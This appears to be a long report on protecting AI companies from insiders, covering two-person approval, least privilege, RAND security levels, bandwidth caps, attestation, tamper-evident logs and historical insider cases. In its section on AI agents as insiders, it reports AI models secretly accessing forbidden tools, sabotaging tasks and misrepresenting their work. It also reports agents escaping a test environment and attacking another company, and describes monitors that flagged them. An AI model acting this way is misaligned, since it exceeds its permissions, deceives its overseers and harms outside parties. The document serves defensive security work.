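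The US Air Force's two-person rule is meant to ensure that nobody can carry out an incorrect or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon alone (*USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, 2013). Each of the two people must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to spot a wrong act promptly. By that standard, a colleague who approves a change to a model's training code without understanding it doesn't count as a second person.

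### One request to copy a model's weights

Suppose an engineer has to copy a new model's weights to a second data centre to install it there. With an administrator's login, she could do this with one command, and she could just as easily send the weights somewhere else. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes how Google limits what its engineers can do. An AI company could handle her request in a similar way.

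She first submits a request to a small program that can only copy a named model between servers on an approved list. She never logs in to the weight store. Barrett and colleagues prefer narrow tools because someone with an open login can do almost anything, and the login record shows little about what they did next. She must also cite the work order for the installation. The program checks that the order is open, belongs to her and concerns this model, so she can't just type in a plausible reason.

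The program then picks an approver from a short list of people who understand installations. She can't choose him, and he shouldn't report to her. He sees her name, the exact version of the model, the copy's source and destination, the work order, and how often anyone has copied this model in the past month, because any of these details might expose a theft. If the second data centre already received its copy last week, he should refuse and ask why it needs another. A message that asked him only to approve "access to the weight store" would give him nothing to check.

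A company's office computers tend to be alike, so an outsider who can break into one may be able to break into several and then both make and approve a request. The engineer therefore also confirms the request on a locked-down phone. This check doesn't stop an engineer who is herself the threat, so the company still needs a second person to approve the request.

Once he agrees, the program makes the copy, so neither of them handles the file. The permission lapses when the copy finishes, or after two hours if something goes wrong. If she needs another copy, she has to ask again. The program keeps a record that neither of them can alter, and someone from another team later checks a sample of these records.

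Without a reliable record, a company may never learn who was responsible. In August 2014, an insider at Doel-4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, drained the lubricant from its turbine, causing about $200 million of damage. Investigators could not identify the culprit, according to Bunn and Sagan's 2018 presentation, *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*.

The procedure works only if the servers block every other way of copying the file, which depends on hardware and network controls. It also takes time, so Barrett and colleagues advise companies to save their strictest rules for the most dangerous kinds of access. They see benefits in letting engineers read most of the company's source code, because engineers learn from it, fix faults outside their own area, and notice when a colleague writes something improper. An AI company has to be more careful, because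 some of its code contains research insights that a rival would want. But if a team hides its code from everyone else, colleagues outside the team who might have spotted sabotage can't see it.

### How much does each measure help?

Suppose 500 people could each copy the weights alone, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of turning disloyal in a given year. These figures are illustrative, and 0.1% a year is far above the known rate of espionage among Americans with security clearances. Each person has a 99.9% chance of staying loyal that year, so the chance that all 500 do is 0.999^500, or about 61%. That leaves about a 39% chance that at least one turns disloyal.

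For a theft that takes two people, the company can also subtract the 30% chance that exactly one person turns, which leaves 9%.

| Who could carry out the theft | Chance in one year that enough people turn disloyal |
|---|---|
| Any one of 500 people | 39% |
| Any one of 500, after vetting halves each person's risk | 22% |
| Any one of 20 people | 2% |
| Any two of 500 people together | 9% |
| Any two of 20 people together | 0.02% |

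Shortening the list of people with access reduces risk more than vetting them does, because it is easier to do on a large scale. To match the effect of cutting the list from 500 people to 20, vetting would have to remove about 96% of each person's risk, and no known check removes nearly that much. A company can often cut most of the names by removing people who haven't used their access in the past year.

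A two-person rule gives less protection when many people are authorized. Among 20 people there are 190 possible pairs, and among 500 there are 124,750. If each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, there is about a 9% chance that at least two of the 500 are disloyal, compared with a 2% chance that at least one of the 20 is. Under that assumption, the company would be safer letting 20 people act alone than letting any two of 500 act together. The 9% somewhat overstates the danger, though, because two disloyal people would still have to find each other, and either could expose herself by sounding out the wrong colleague.

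Vetting becomes more useful once a theft takes two people. If vetting halves each person's risk of becoming disloyal, it halves the danger from people who can act alone but cuts the danger from pairs to a quarter, because both people have to become disloyal. For the 20 people, the chance that two would do so would fall from 0.02% to about 0.005%.

The 0.02% figure covers a single year in which everyone starts out loyal. If disloyal people stay and nobody finds them, they accumulate. After ten years, the chance that at least two of the 20 are disloyal is about 1.7%, roughly 90 times the one-year figure. A company with a two-person rule therefore still has reason to look for the first disloyal person, even though that person can't act alone.

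### When people turn together

The calculation treats each person's loyalty as independent, but colleagues influence each other. A foreign service that recruits one engineer may ask her whom else it should approach. A round of dismissals can anger a whole team at once. Friends cover for each other, and a manager can tell a junior engineer to approve something.

Even a small chance that one disloyal person can recruit another makes a disloyal pair much more likely. If anyone among the 20 who turns has a 5% chance of winning over a colleague, the yearly chance of a disloyal pair rises from 0.02% to about 0.12%. That is six times as high, but still far below the 2% chance that at least one person turns, so the two-person rule is still worth having.

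Conspiracies seem to be more common than people who run security systems expect. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider crimes in which about 10% involved several insiders, but they also describe a survey of nuclear security experts in which nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. In 1998 a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which might have been enough for a bomb. In their 2018 presentation, Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of major heists that found more conspiracies than lone insiders. That is consistent with the 10% figure if large robberies usually take more people than small ones.

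Requiring two people to act together can also fail if criminals coerce them both. At Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, opening the vault took two managers. In 2004 thieves dressed as policemen took the managers' families hostage and made the two men help them steal £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. An AI company could reduce this danger by keeping its list of approvers confidential and including people in different cities, since kidnapping two families at once is much harder if they live far apart.

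Adding people can make a target less safe. After death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, officials worried about outside attackers and sent extra security staff to her residence. That October two of her own guards, one who had served her for years and one who had recently joined, killed her together. Both were Sikhs, and she had ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists a few months earlier. Guards are also a risk at ordinary sites. Bunn and Sagan cite a finding that guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry.

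Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random for each sensitive operation, so that a corrupt pair could work together only by luck. If one person in a group of 20 has a single accomplice and software picks her approver from the other 19, the accomplice will get the request about 5% of the time. Otherwise an honest colleague will get it. Random choice helps much less when the whole team shares a grievance, and it doesn't help at all against a chief executive who can rewrite the rule or dismiss anyone who refuses.

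### Leeson, Snowden and Ivins

The British bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 because of trades by Nick Leeson, who managed its futures business in Singapore. Leeson also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades. A settlements office normally checks a trader's reports of what he bought and sold against other records. Because Leeson controlled both trading and settlement, he could hide his losses in an account numbered 88888 while he reported profits to London. The losses reached about £827 million, more than the bank's capital.

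In 1994, the year before Barings collapsed, its internal auditors visited Singapore, reported that Leeson could override the controls, and recommended taking the settlements office away from him. Barings left him in charge of it. There were also reasons to doubt his character, since he had failed to get a trading licence in London after leaving a court judgment for debt off his application. A stricter employer might have kept him away from trading for that, though many people conceal debts and never cause losses like his. Independent bookkeepers would probably have found the losses while they were small, even if they trusted him.

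In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), copied a vast number of classified files and gave many of them to journalists. He had more access than most of his colleagues because he was a systems administrator, whose job included keeping the computers running and looking for security weaknesses. According to Bunn and Sagan's presentation, he had arranged a transfer to a site in Hawaii that had not yet installed software to detect unusual activity, so he could collect files with simple automated tools without anyone noticing. They quote James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, as saying that the whole system was "based on personal trust".

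After the leaks, the NSA's director told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for systems administrators. People disagree about whether Snowden was right to leak, but someone who wanted to sell the files could have used the same gap. The FBI had a similar problem with Robert Hanssen, a counterintelligence analyst who spied for Russia. He could search the FBI's database for his name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. At an AI company, the people the security team watches most closely shouldn't be able to read the team's case files.

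The case of Bruce Ivins is less certain, because no court tried him. In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax, and five died. The Justice Department concluded that the sender was Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at an army laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him. Scientists who later reviewed the FBI's laboratory work found that it could not by itself prove where the spores came from.

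Bunn and Sagan report that before then, therapists had found Ivins highly dangerous, he had complained of his own paranoia, and subordinates had said they were afraid of him. Nobody reviewed the therapists' records or acted on what the subordinates said. He had been eccentric for so long that his colleagues no longer paid much attention to strange behaviour. Bunn and Sagan also doubt that he meant to kill anyone, and think he probably wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax. If so, an investigator looking for disloyalty would have been looking for the wrong motive.

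The Justice Department's investigators also found that Ivins had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out. If they were right about him, a rule requiring two qualified people to be present whenever anyone handled anthrax would have hindered him, even though nobody had understood the warning signs. The rule would also have been hard to staff, because experiments often need attention at night and few people have the training. AI companies can require a second person more easily, because approving a request to copy a file takes a colleague a minute and can be done from anywhere.

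### Approvals that nobody reads

Because approving a request is quick, people may stop reading what they approve. Nearly every request is honest, so approvers who agree to everything will rarely be wrong, and their colleagues will like them for never causing delays. Barrett and colleagues warn that reviews can turn into rubber stamps if the company's culture doesn't support reviewing.

Suppose approvers agree to one request in ten without reading it. A disloyal engineer who makes ten bad requests then has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. She can keep trying only if a refusal has no consequences, so the company should have somebody look into each refused request for model weights. Most will turn out to be mistakes, and there should be few enough to check.

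Some approvers will agree to a request even though they find it odd. An engineer may not dare to refuse her manager, or a senior colleague standing at her desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting her report the request to a security team afterwards, or having someone else audit a share of all approvals. Either is reasonable for a change that the company can reverse, but nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model. If a request involves model weights, she should be able to pass it to the security team before anyone acts on it, without her manager finding out.

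A company can check whether approvers read what they approve by mixing in false requests that have, for example, a wrong destination or an expired work order. This also gives approvers a reason to pay attention, because they will see bad requests more often. Such tests are useful only if the people being tested don't know the details in advance. Bunn and Sagan give an example from Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores uranium for nuclear weapons. Wackenhut, the company that guarded it, could earn bonuses for doing well in mock attacks. In 2004 an official investigation found that Wackenhut managers had told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. Some participants said the guards had also disabled the sensors that recorded when they were shot.

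### Emergencies and shortcuts

An approval system will eventually block someone who urgently needs to act, and a faulty update might lock everybody out. Google therefore keeps a "breakglass" mechanism that lets certain staff bypass the authorisation system. Barrett and colleagues advise companies to limit it to the team that keeps a service running and to monitor every use. If access doesn't normally depend on being in the building, they would allow the bypass only from particular rooms with extra physical security.

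At Google, team members may review the past week's breakglass uses together. They know the work well enough to notice if a colleague keeps using breakglass to reach a file she doesn't need. If the whole team often uses breakglass for the same job, they probably need a safer tool for that job.

The US Air Force lets crews break the two-person rule if an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon, but it doesn't count exercises for a war plan as emergencies. An AI company could likewise decide in advance that a launch date or an impatient customer doesn't count as an emergency. It should also identify actions that are safer when one person can take them quickly. For example, anyone on duty should be able to cut off a suspicious transfer without waiting for a colleague, because the company can restart it if the suspicion was wrong. But probably no emergency would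 require a lone engineer to copy the weights to an outside server.

People also break rules on ordinary days to get their work done. On a visit to a Russian nuclear institute, Bunn saw two radiation detectors in the corridor leading to a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday, a building next door released enough radiation to set off the more sensitive detector, so the staff switched it off that day, and any insider planning a theft from the vault would have known this.

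At Y-12 in 2012, a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through the fences and set off several alarms, but nobody checked until they had spent some time hammering on the wall of the building that held the uranium. The protesters were outsiders, but an insider would have known in advance that the guards had stopped responding to alarms.

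Bunn and Sagan cite one specialist's estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless, absurd or harmful. Nobody has measured the share, but a company can ask its staff which rules they ignore, then drop those rules or make them easier to follow. People who have to break three silly rules every day may not stop to think before they break an important one. The colleague who scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google while Ding was in China may have thought of it as a small favour.

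### When one of the two is an AI agent

Some staff at AI companies now hand part of their work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. An agent needs access to files and tools, so it can cause the same kinds of harm as an employee. Martin and Mercer point out that their definition of an insider also works for AI if one replaces "person" with "entity". Pistillo and colleagues note, however, that most American government rules on insider risk refer to people or personnel, so they may not cover a model with access to classified networks.

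In experiments, AI models have secretly tried to access off-limits tools, sabotaged tasks and misrepresented what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that models will behave the same way in ordinary use. An agent without these tendencies could still do harm by misunderstanding an instruction or obeying one that an outsider had hidden in a document.

A company that follows least privilege would give each AI agent its own identity, with access only to what its task needs, and would end that access when the task is done. The simplest setup is to let an agent use the login of the employee who starts it, but the agent can then reach everything she can, even if its task is to tidy up one spreadsheet. If files go missing, the logs will show her name whether she or the agent took them.

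Agents can also defeat a two-person rule by accident. If an engineer's agent files a request and she approves it, or she files it and her agent approves it, the system may record two parties although only one person was involved. For approvals, the company should count a person and all the agents she controls as one party.

A company might instead use a separate AI system as an approver. It can read every request in full, and it doesn't get bored or worry about annoying a manager. The company could also test it on thousands of false requests, far more than a human approver would tolerate. It might still do worse on real requests than in tests, particularly if it can tell the two apart.

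Using several copies of the same model as approvers adds little protection, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Wording that persuades one copy to approve a theft will probably persuade the others. Models from different developers should differ more, though they may share some weaknesses because they learned from much of the same text. Anyone who can edit an approver's instructions on their own can decide what it approves, so the company would need a two-person rule for changing those instructions.

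For the most dangerous actions, it is safest to let an AI system refuse a request or send it to the security team, but never to let its approval replace a person's. If someone tampers with the system, it can delay work but can't release the weights. Agents may also file far more requests than employees do, and human approvers who face hundreds a day will stop reading them. Most agents should therefore have only access that needs no approval, so that people have time to read the few requests that matter.

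## Which technical limits hold whoever has the access?

A rule that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights achieves little if an engineer can copy the file without using the approval system. To enforce the rule, the company must build limits into its networks, chips and software that apply equally to a new contractor and a senior administrator. Such limits can protect well against weight theft, but somebody always controls the keys or settings.

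### RAND's five levels

A 2024 RAND study grades a company's protection of its model weights by the strongest attackers the company could probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the same scale to research insights, and several of the measures below come from their version.

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice |
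| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, and insiders acting on their own | Staff use models through interfaces that resist copying; an insider-threat programme; separate networks for sensitive work |
| SL4 | Routine operations of the most capable states | Isolated, shielded facilities; vetting to a government standard |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of those states | Stricter compartments; limits on travel and communication |

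Insiders first appear as a named threat at SL3 in RAND's security levels. A company at SL3 should be able to stop a disgruntled engineer who acts alone, but it may not stop one whom a capable intelligence service has recruited and equipped. Defending against that kind of insider falls under SL4 or SL5. The levels are informed judgements about what would work, because RAND relied heavily on interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats.

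Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI companies could start on the first three levels today. They expect the top two to change how a company operates and perhaps require the government's help. A company may choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights.

### What the SL5 draft requires

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns the highest security level into engineering requirements. The hypothetical attacker has the equivalent of a thousand skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029, so this first version mainly covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

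A company would keep its most dangerous models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and every program that reads them directly, including those that train and run the models. Each enclave would occupy a single site. Only tested and cryptographically signed programs could run there, and nobody could write and run code on the spot. Researchers would try new ideas elsewhere on the network.

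The draft bans microphones, cameras and wireless devices from any room where someone can reach protected information, and requires walls that keep conversations from being overheard outside. These rules would have helped against the recorder at OpenAI only if the company had applied them to its executive conference room.

Thiergart and colleagues list many open questions. Besides their doubts about private vetting, they don't know whether anyone can reliably detect harmful material hidden in training data, or whether suitable chips will be on sale in time. They also ask whether a company's own chief security officer, who is an insider too, can meaningfully certify its facilities, as the draft now allows.

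### Capping the data that can leave

Model weights are enormous compared with the text a model produces, so a company can slow the theft of weights by installing a device that limits how much data can leave the weight enclave each second. The limit applies to all data equally, so it works even if the monitoring software fails to detect the theft.

The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits.

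| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

If a company capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second and checked it once a week, it would notice a theft before 8% of the model file had gone, and that fragment would not run. The cap would still let through about 60 pages of plain text a second, which is plenty for a research team.

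A cap of one megabit per second is far too low for a popular product. If each answer streams out at 200 characters, or 1,600 bits, a second, that cap allows about 625 answers at once. Serving 100,000 customers at once would take 160 megabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in 14 hours. A cap therefore gives much better protection to a model that only staff use than to one that the public uses. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the weights are far larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. They don't suggest a rate, because the right one depends on the model's size and on the attacker a company fears.

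The cap prevents bulk copying over the network, whoever attempts it. It doesn't stop an employee from asking a model for help with a weapon or altering the model in place. Larger transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives, so the company has to trust the people who carry the drives and hold the keys. It also has to trust whoever sets the cap, and should require a second person's approval before anyone raises it.

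### Hiding the weights from the administrator

A cap limits what leaves the enclave, but an administrator inside may still be able to read the weights. Companies can encrypt the weights on disk, but the computer has to decrypt them into memory to run the model, and whoever administers an ordinary computer can read its memory.

Confidential computing closes this gap by running software in protected hardware that keeps data hidden even from the machine's administrators. The company needs some way to know that the hardware is genuine and runs the right software before it sends the weights there. Remote attestation provides this in six steps:

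1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which serves as the chip's identity.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a *hash* of its software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different one.
3. The chip signs the hashes with its secret key and sends them to a separate key server.
4. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
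5. If everything matches, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only this chip can use.
6. The chip decrypts the weights in its own protected memory and encrypts any data again before the rest of the machine can read it.

If an administrator replaces the approved program with another, the hash changes and the decryption key never arrives. She can still switch the machine off, delay its work or see how busy it is. If her job includes using the model, she can also send it questions. Confidential computing therefore keeps her from reading the weights, but not from disrupting the work or misusing the model's answers.

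The company also has to trust the chip maker, which installs the secret keys and signs the chip's internal software. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who tampered with a chip during manufacturing could defeat every other protection. They recommend that companies test a sample of chips on delivery, but few companies could inspect a modern chip completely. The company must also trust the people who run the key server and maintain the list of approved software. If one administrator does both jobs and also runs the machine itself, attestation limits her very little, so the company should divide the work between teams.

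Current products fall short of the draft. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, some protections depend on the computer's main processor instead of the AI chip itself, and manufacturers generally don't promise that commercial designs will withstand a physical attack. Programs that are harmless alone might also leak data in combination, so approving each one separately isn't enough, and today's chips can't check for such combinations. Manufacturers have to add features like these years before a chip goes on sale.

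The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. Employees of Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies, helped write the paper, but neither priority is among the recommendations flagged in the paper as matching Irregular's business.

### Checking what the software was built from

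Attestation can confirm that a machine runs the approved program, but not that the program is free of malicious code, so somebody has to review it first. Engineers write and review software as readable source code, which another program then *builds* into the form that a computer runs. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had inserted malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds while the company's machines were building it. Reviewing the source code alone would not have revealed the malicious code, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the update.

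To prevent this, a company can require every change to go through the same steps. An engineer proposes the change and a colleague reviews it. A shared build system, which neither of them controls, then produces the finished program and signs a record of which source code it used. The servers run only programs that have this record. Google says it works this way, using a check called Binary Authorization for Borg, partly to reduce the risk from its own insiders.

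The build system is now the weak point, because whoever runs it could alter a program after the review. A *reproducible build* reduces this risk. Engineers remove everything that makes two builds of the same source differ, such as timestamps, so that any machine produces an identical file. A second team builds the program independently and compares the hashes. If the hashes differ, somebody has changed something or made a mistake, and the program is not deployed until the teams find out which.

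The same sequence can protect a system prompt or a safety filter. If Grok's servers had accepted only prompts with a signed record of review, the unauthorised change at xAI in May 2025 would have been much harder to make.

Models are difficult to reproduce exactly. Thousands of chips work in parallel during training, and they may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Computers round after each addition, so the totals differ slightly, and the differences grow over weeks of training. A full second training run would also cost as much as the first. A company can instead record hashes of the training data, the code and the copies of the model saved during training. An auditor could then rerun a short stretch of the training and check that the result is close to the saved copy.

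These records would expose an engineer who swapped one model file for another, but not harmful training data that a colleague had approved without spotting the problem. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, but they concede that the best current methods don't work against sophisticated attackers. Reviewed builds make it hard for one person to secretly change a model or its safeguards. The company still has to trust its reviewers' judgement and the people who hold the signing keys.

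### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

Someone who uses a model in a permitted way for a forbidden purpose triggers none of these protections. For this kind of misuse, the company depends on a record of people's prompts and the model's responses.

That record is of little use if the person it describes can edit it. One remedy is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. If an administrator later changes entry 400 in a log of 1,000, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 401. To hide this, she would have to recalculate the hashes in all the later entries, which would change the final hash. If the company gives each day's final hash to someone outside her team, such as an auditor, that person can detect the change by comparing the saved hash with one recalculated from the log.

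The chain shows that somebody altered or removed an entry, but it can't restore the entry, so the company also needs copies that person can't reach. It also can't show what the system never recorded. Entries should come directly from the servers that run the model, because an employee may control her own laptop. The company must still trust whoever decides what the servers record.

A useful log entry records the person, the model version, the question, the answer and the task. An engineer testing whether a model without safety filters will explain how to make a pathogen has to ask alarming questions. A colleague can compare her questions with the tests she was supposed to run and ask about any that don't fit.

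Storing these records costs little, but reading them all is impractical. If 2,000 employees each exchange 200 messages a day with internal models, reading all 400,000 exchanges at one minute each would take more than 800 people working full time. Software therefore has to pick out the few that people read, and it will raise false alarms. The log is also dangerous, since it contains confidential research and whatever harmful answers the tests produced. Only a few people should be able to open it, and the system should record each time they do.

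Delaney and colleagues propose that companies tell regulators how many people have each level of access to internal models and how they log use of those models. Regulators could easily compare the counts from year to year, and a company that could not supply them would probably not know who could misuse its models.

### Why ideas slip past these limits

With outbound data capped at one megabit per second, copying out a terabyte of weights takes three months, but sending a one-page description of a new training method takes 16 milliseconds. No company could set the cap low enough to block that page and still get any work done. Confidential computing also can't hide a training method from the researchers who have to read it to improve it.

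Logs help somewhat more, since they can show who opened a design document. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways insights could leak, and many of them involve no computer. The technical measures that protect a model's weights also give insights some indirect protection, because a thief who obtains the weights can work out some of the methods behind the model.

A company can also limit how many people see each method. OpenAI's critics say it did this badly for years. In a Reuters investigation published by NDTV in November 2026, five people familiar with the matter said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, so anyone who could open it could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The store's size may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it.

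### What the laboratories say they do

Nearly everything known about the controls at AI companies comes from the companies themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a restriction on which programs may run on staff computers, and limits on outgoing data. It described the data limits as unfinished, but expected them to eventually become tight enough that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before somebody noticed.

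Anthropic also named two groups of insiders that its policy did not claim to stop: people whom a state had compromised, and "sophisticated" insiders. The second group included employees who had access to systems that process the weights, or could request it. These employees could be a large share of the technical staff, and they have the best opportunity to steal a model. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the exclusion, since outsiders can't check whether a company meets a target it hasn't published.

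Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to set targets. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection at about SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks, about SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. Google DeepMind does not seem to have published evidence that would let outsiders check which level its current systems meet.

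OpenAI has changed the most in recent months, after its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI now uses AI to check changes to its code and to look for people or programs with more access than they need. AI also sorts almost all security alerts before an analyst sees them, but people remain responsible for the most serious decisions.

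OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further changes. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. ITHome reports that a central "control room" can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds, even if the job has no off switch of its own. OpenAI designed these measures mainly to contain AI agents, but some would also constrain people, because an engineer who ran a forbidden job would face the same network barriers and stop command.

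Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test of the new monitoring. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack, and the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it had already studied. A stronger result came in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a faulty setting. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

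### Claims from inside and evidence from outside

The people who spoke to Reuters said staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote a memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models.

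OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It said much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared code store contains no model weights. Both accounts may be true, since the critics mostly describe past practice and OpenAI is describing what it does now. Former employees may also have grievances or out-of-date knowledge, and a company under criticism has a strong incentive to present its defences favourably.

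Outsiders have provided a little evidence. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used employees' ChatGPT accounts to get into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the shared code store. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. In late October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic gave a much milder description of the data, which it said included business contacts and basic account records. Neither firm claimed to have taken weights, which is consistent with companies guarding weights more closely than conversations.

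On 2 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. This is a step towards outside scrutiny, although OpenAI chose the tester and the two companies can decide what to publish. According to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí*, OpenAI has also raised its rewards for outsiders who report security flaws, to as much as $172,000 for the most serious.

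Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for gaps in what AI companies publish about controlling AI agents at work. Companies publish a good deal about access controls, isolated test environments and monitoring, but don't say who writes the policies that these controls enforce. This gap also matters for human insiders, because an access system applies whatever rules it is given. Companies may well have appointed people to write these policies without saying so, but outsiders can't check whether one person could quietly loosen them.

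Delaney and colleagues explain that California and New York require developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use and to follow the plans they describe, but set no minimum standard for them.

### What the limits cost

Tighter controls slow research. Under the SL5 draft, a researcher could not try a quick idea directly on the weights, because every program would first have to pass testing and signing. Companies that train one model across several distant sites might have to stop doing so, since the chips exchange far more data than the cap allows. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could swap drives once a day instead, but they don't know whether training would work that way.

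OpenAI's recent efforts to contain AI agents give some idea of how much security measures can slow a company's work. One person told Reuters that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. That month it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. After the September breach, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It says its new requirements slow releases. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for controls on staff.

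Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. A rough calculation shows why a company might reason this way. Suppose a theft would wipe out a company's six-month lead. Controls that slow its research by 10% set it back about five weeks a year, so they are worthwhile only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by about 20 percentage points. If they slow research by only 2%, a cut of 4 points is enough.

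The calculation includes only the company's lead over its rivals. A stolen model could also help someone attack a hospital's computers, and the company would suffer little of that harm. The level of protection that is rational for the company may therefore be far too low for everyone else. The best argument for a common requirement is that no developer would fall behind the others if all had to accept the same delay. That argument is weaker if developers in other countries don't have to comply.

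Some of these protections, such as a cap on the weight servers and a signed record for each system prompt, also affect few people's daily work, unlike limits on who may discuss a new idea. A company worried about speed could protect its weights and safeguards strictly and accept more risk with most of its insights. Weak security also causes delays. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and although only part of its work stopped, it might have avoided some of that delay by isolating its test systems properly before July.

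## What if the insider runs the organisation?

A chief executive can get around most of a company's security controls by giving an order. An engineer who wants to copy a model's weights needs a colleague's approval, but the chief executive can replace the approver, raise the cap on outgoing data or declare an emergency. The security team works for her, so it is unlikely to vet her as it does everyone else, and an analyst who found something worrying would have to report it to people she can dismiss.

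Governments make similar exceptions for elected leaders. A clerk needs a clearance to read American secrets, but the president and members of Congress get access because voters elected them. Two officers have to turn their keys to launch a missile, yet the president can order the launch without anyone's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later forced him out of the service.

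Objecting can cost people money at an AI company too. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. The company then dropped it.

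### Five days in November 2023

At that time the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and investors could not appoint or dismiss its directors. Two of the six directors, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, ran the company. On 17 November 2023 the other four removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

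Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the removal. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the four directors who had removed him, D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

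On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. According to her, the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. She also said that after she published a research paper he disliked, he misled other directors to try to push her off the board.

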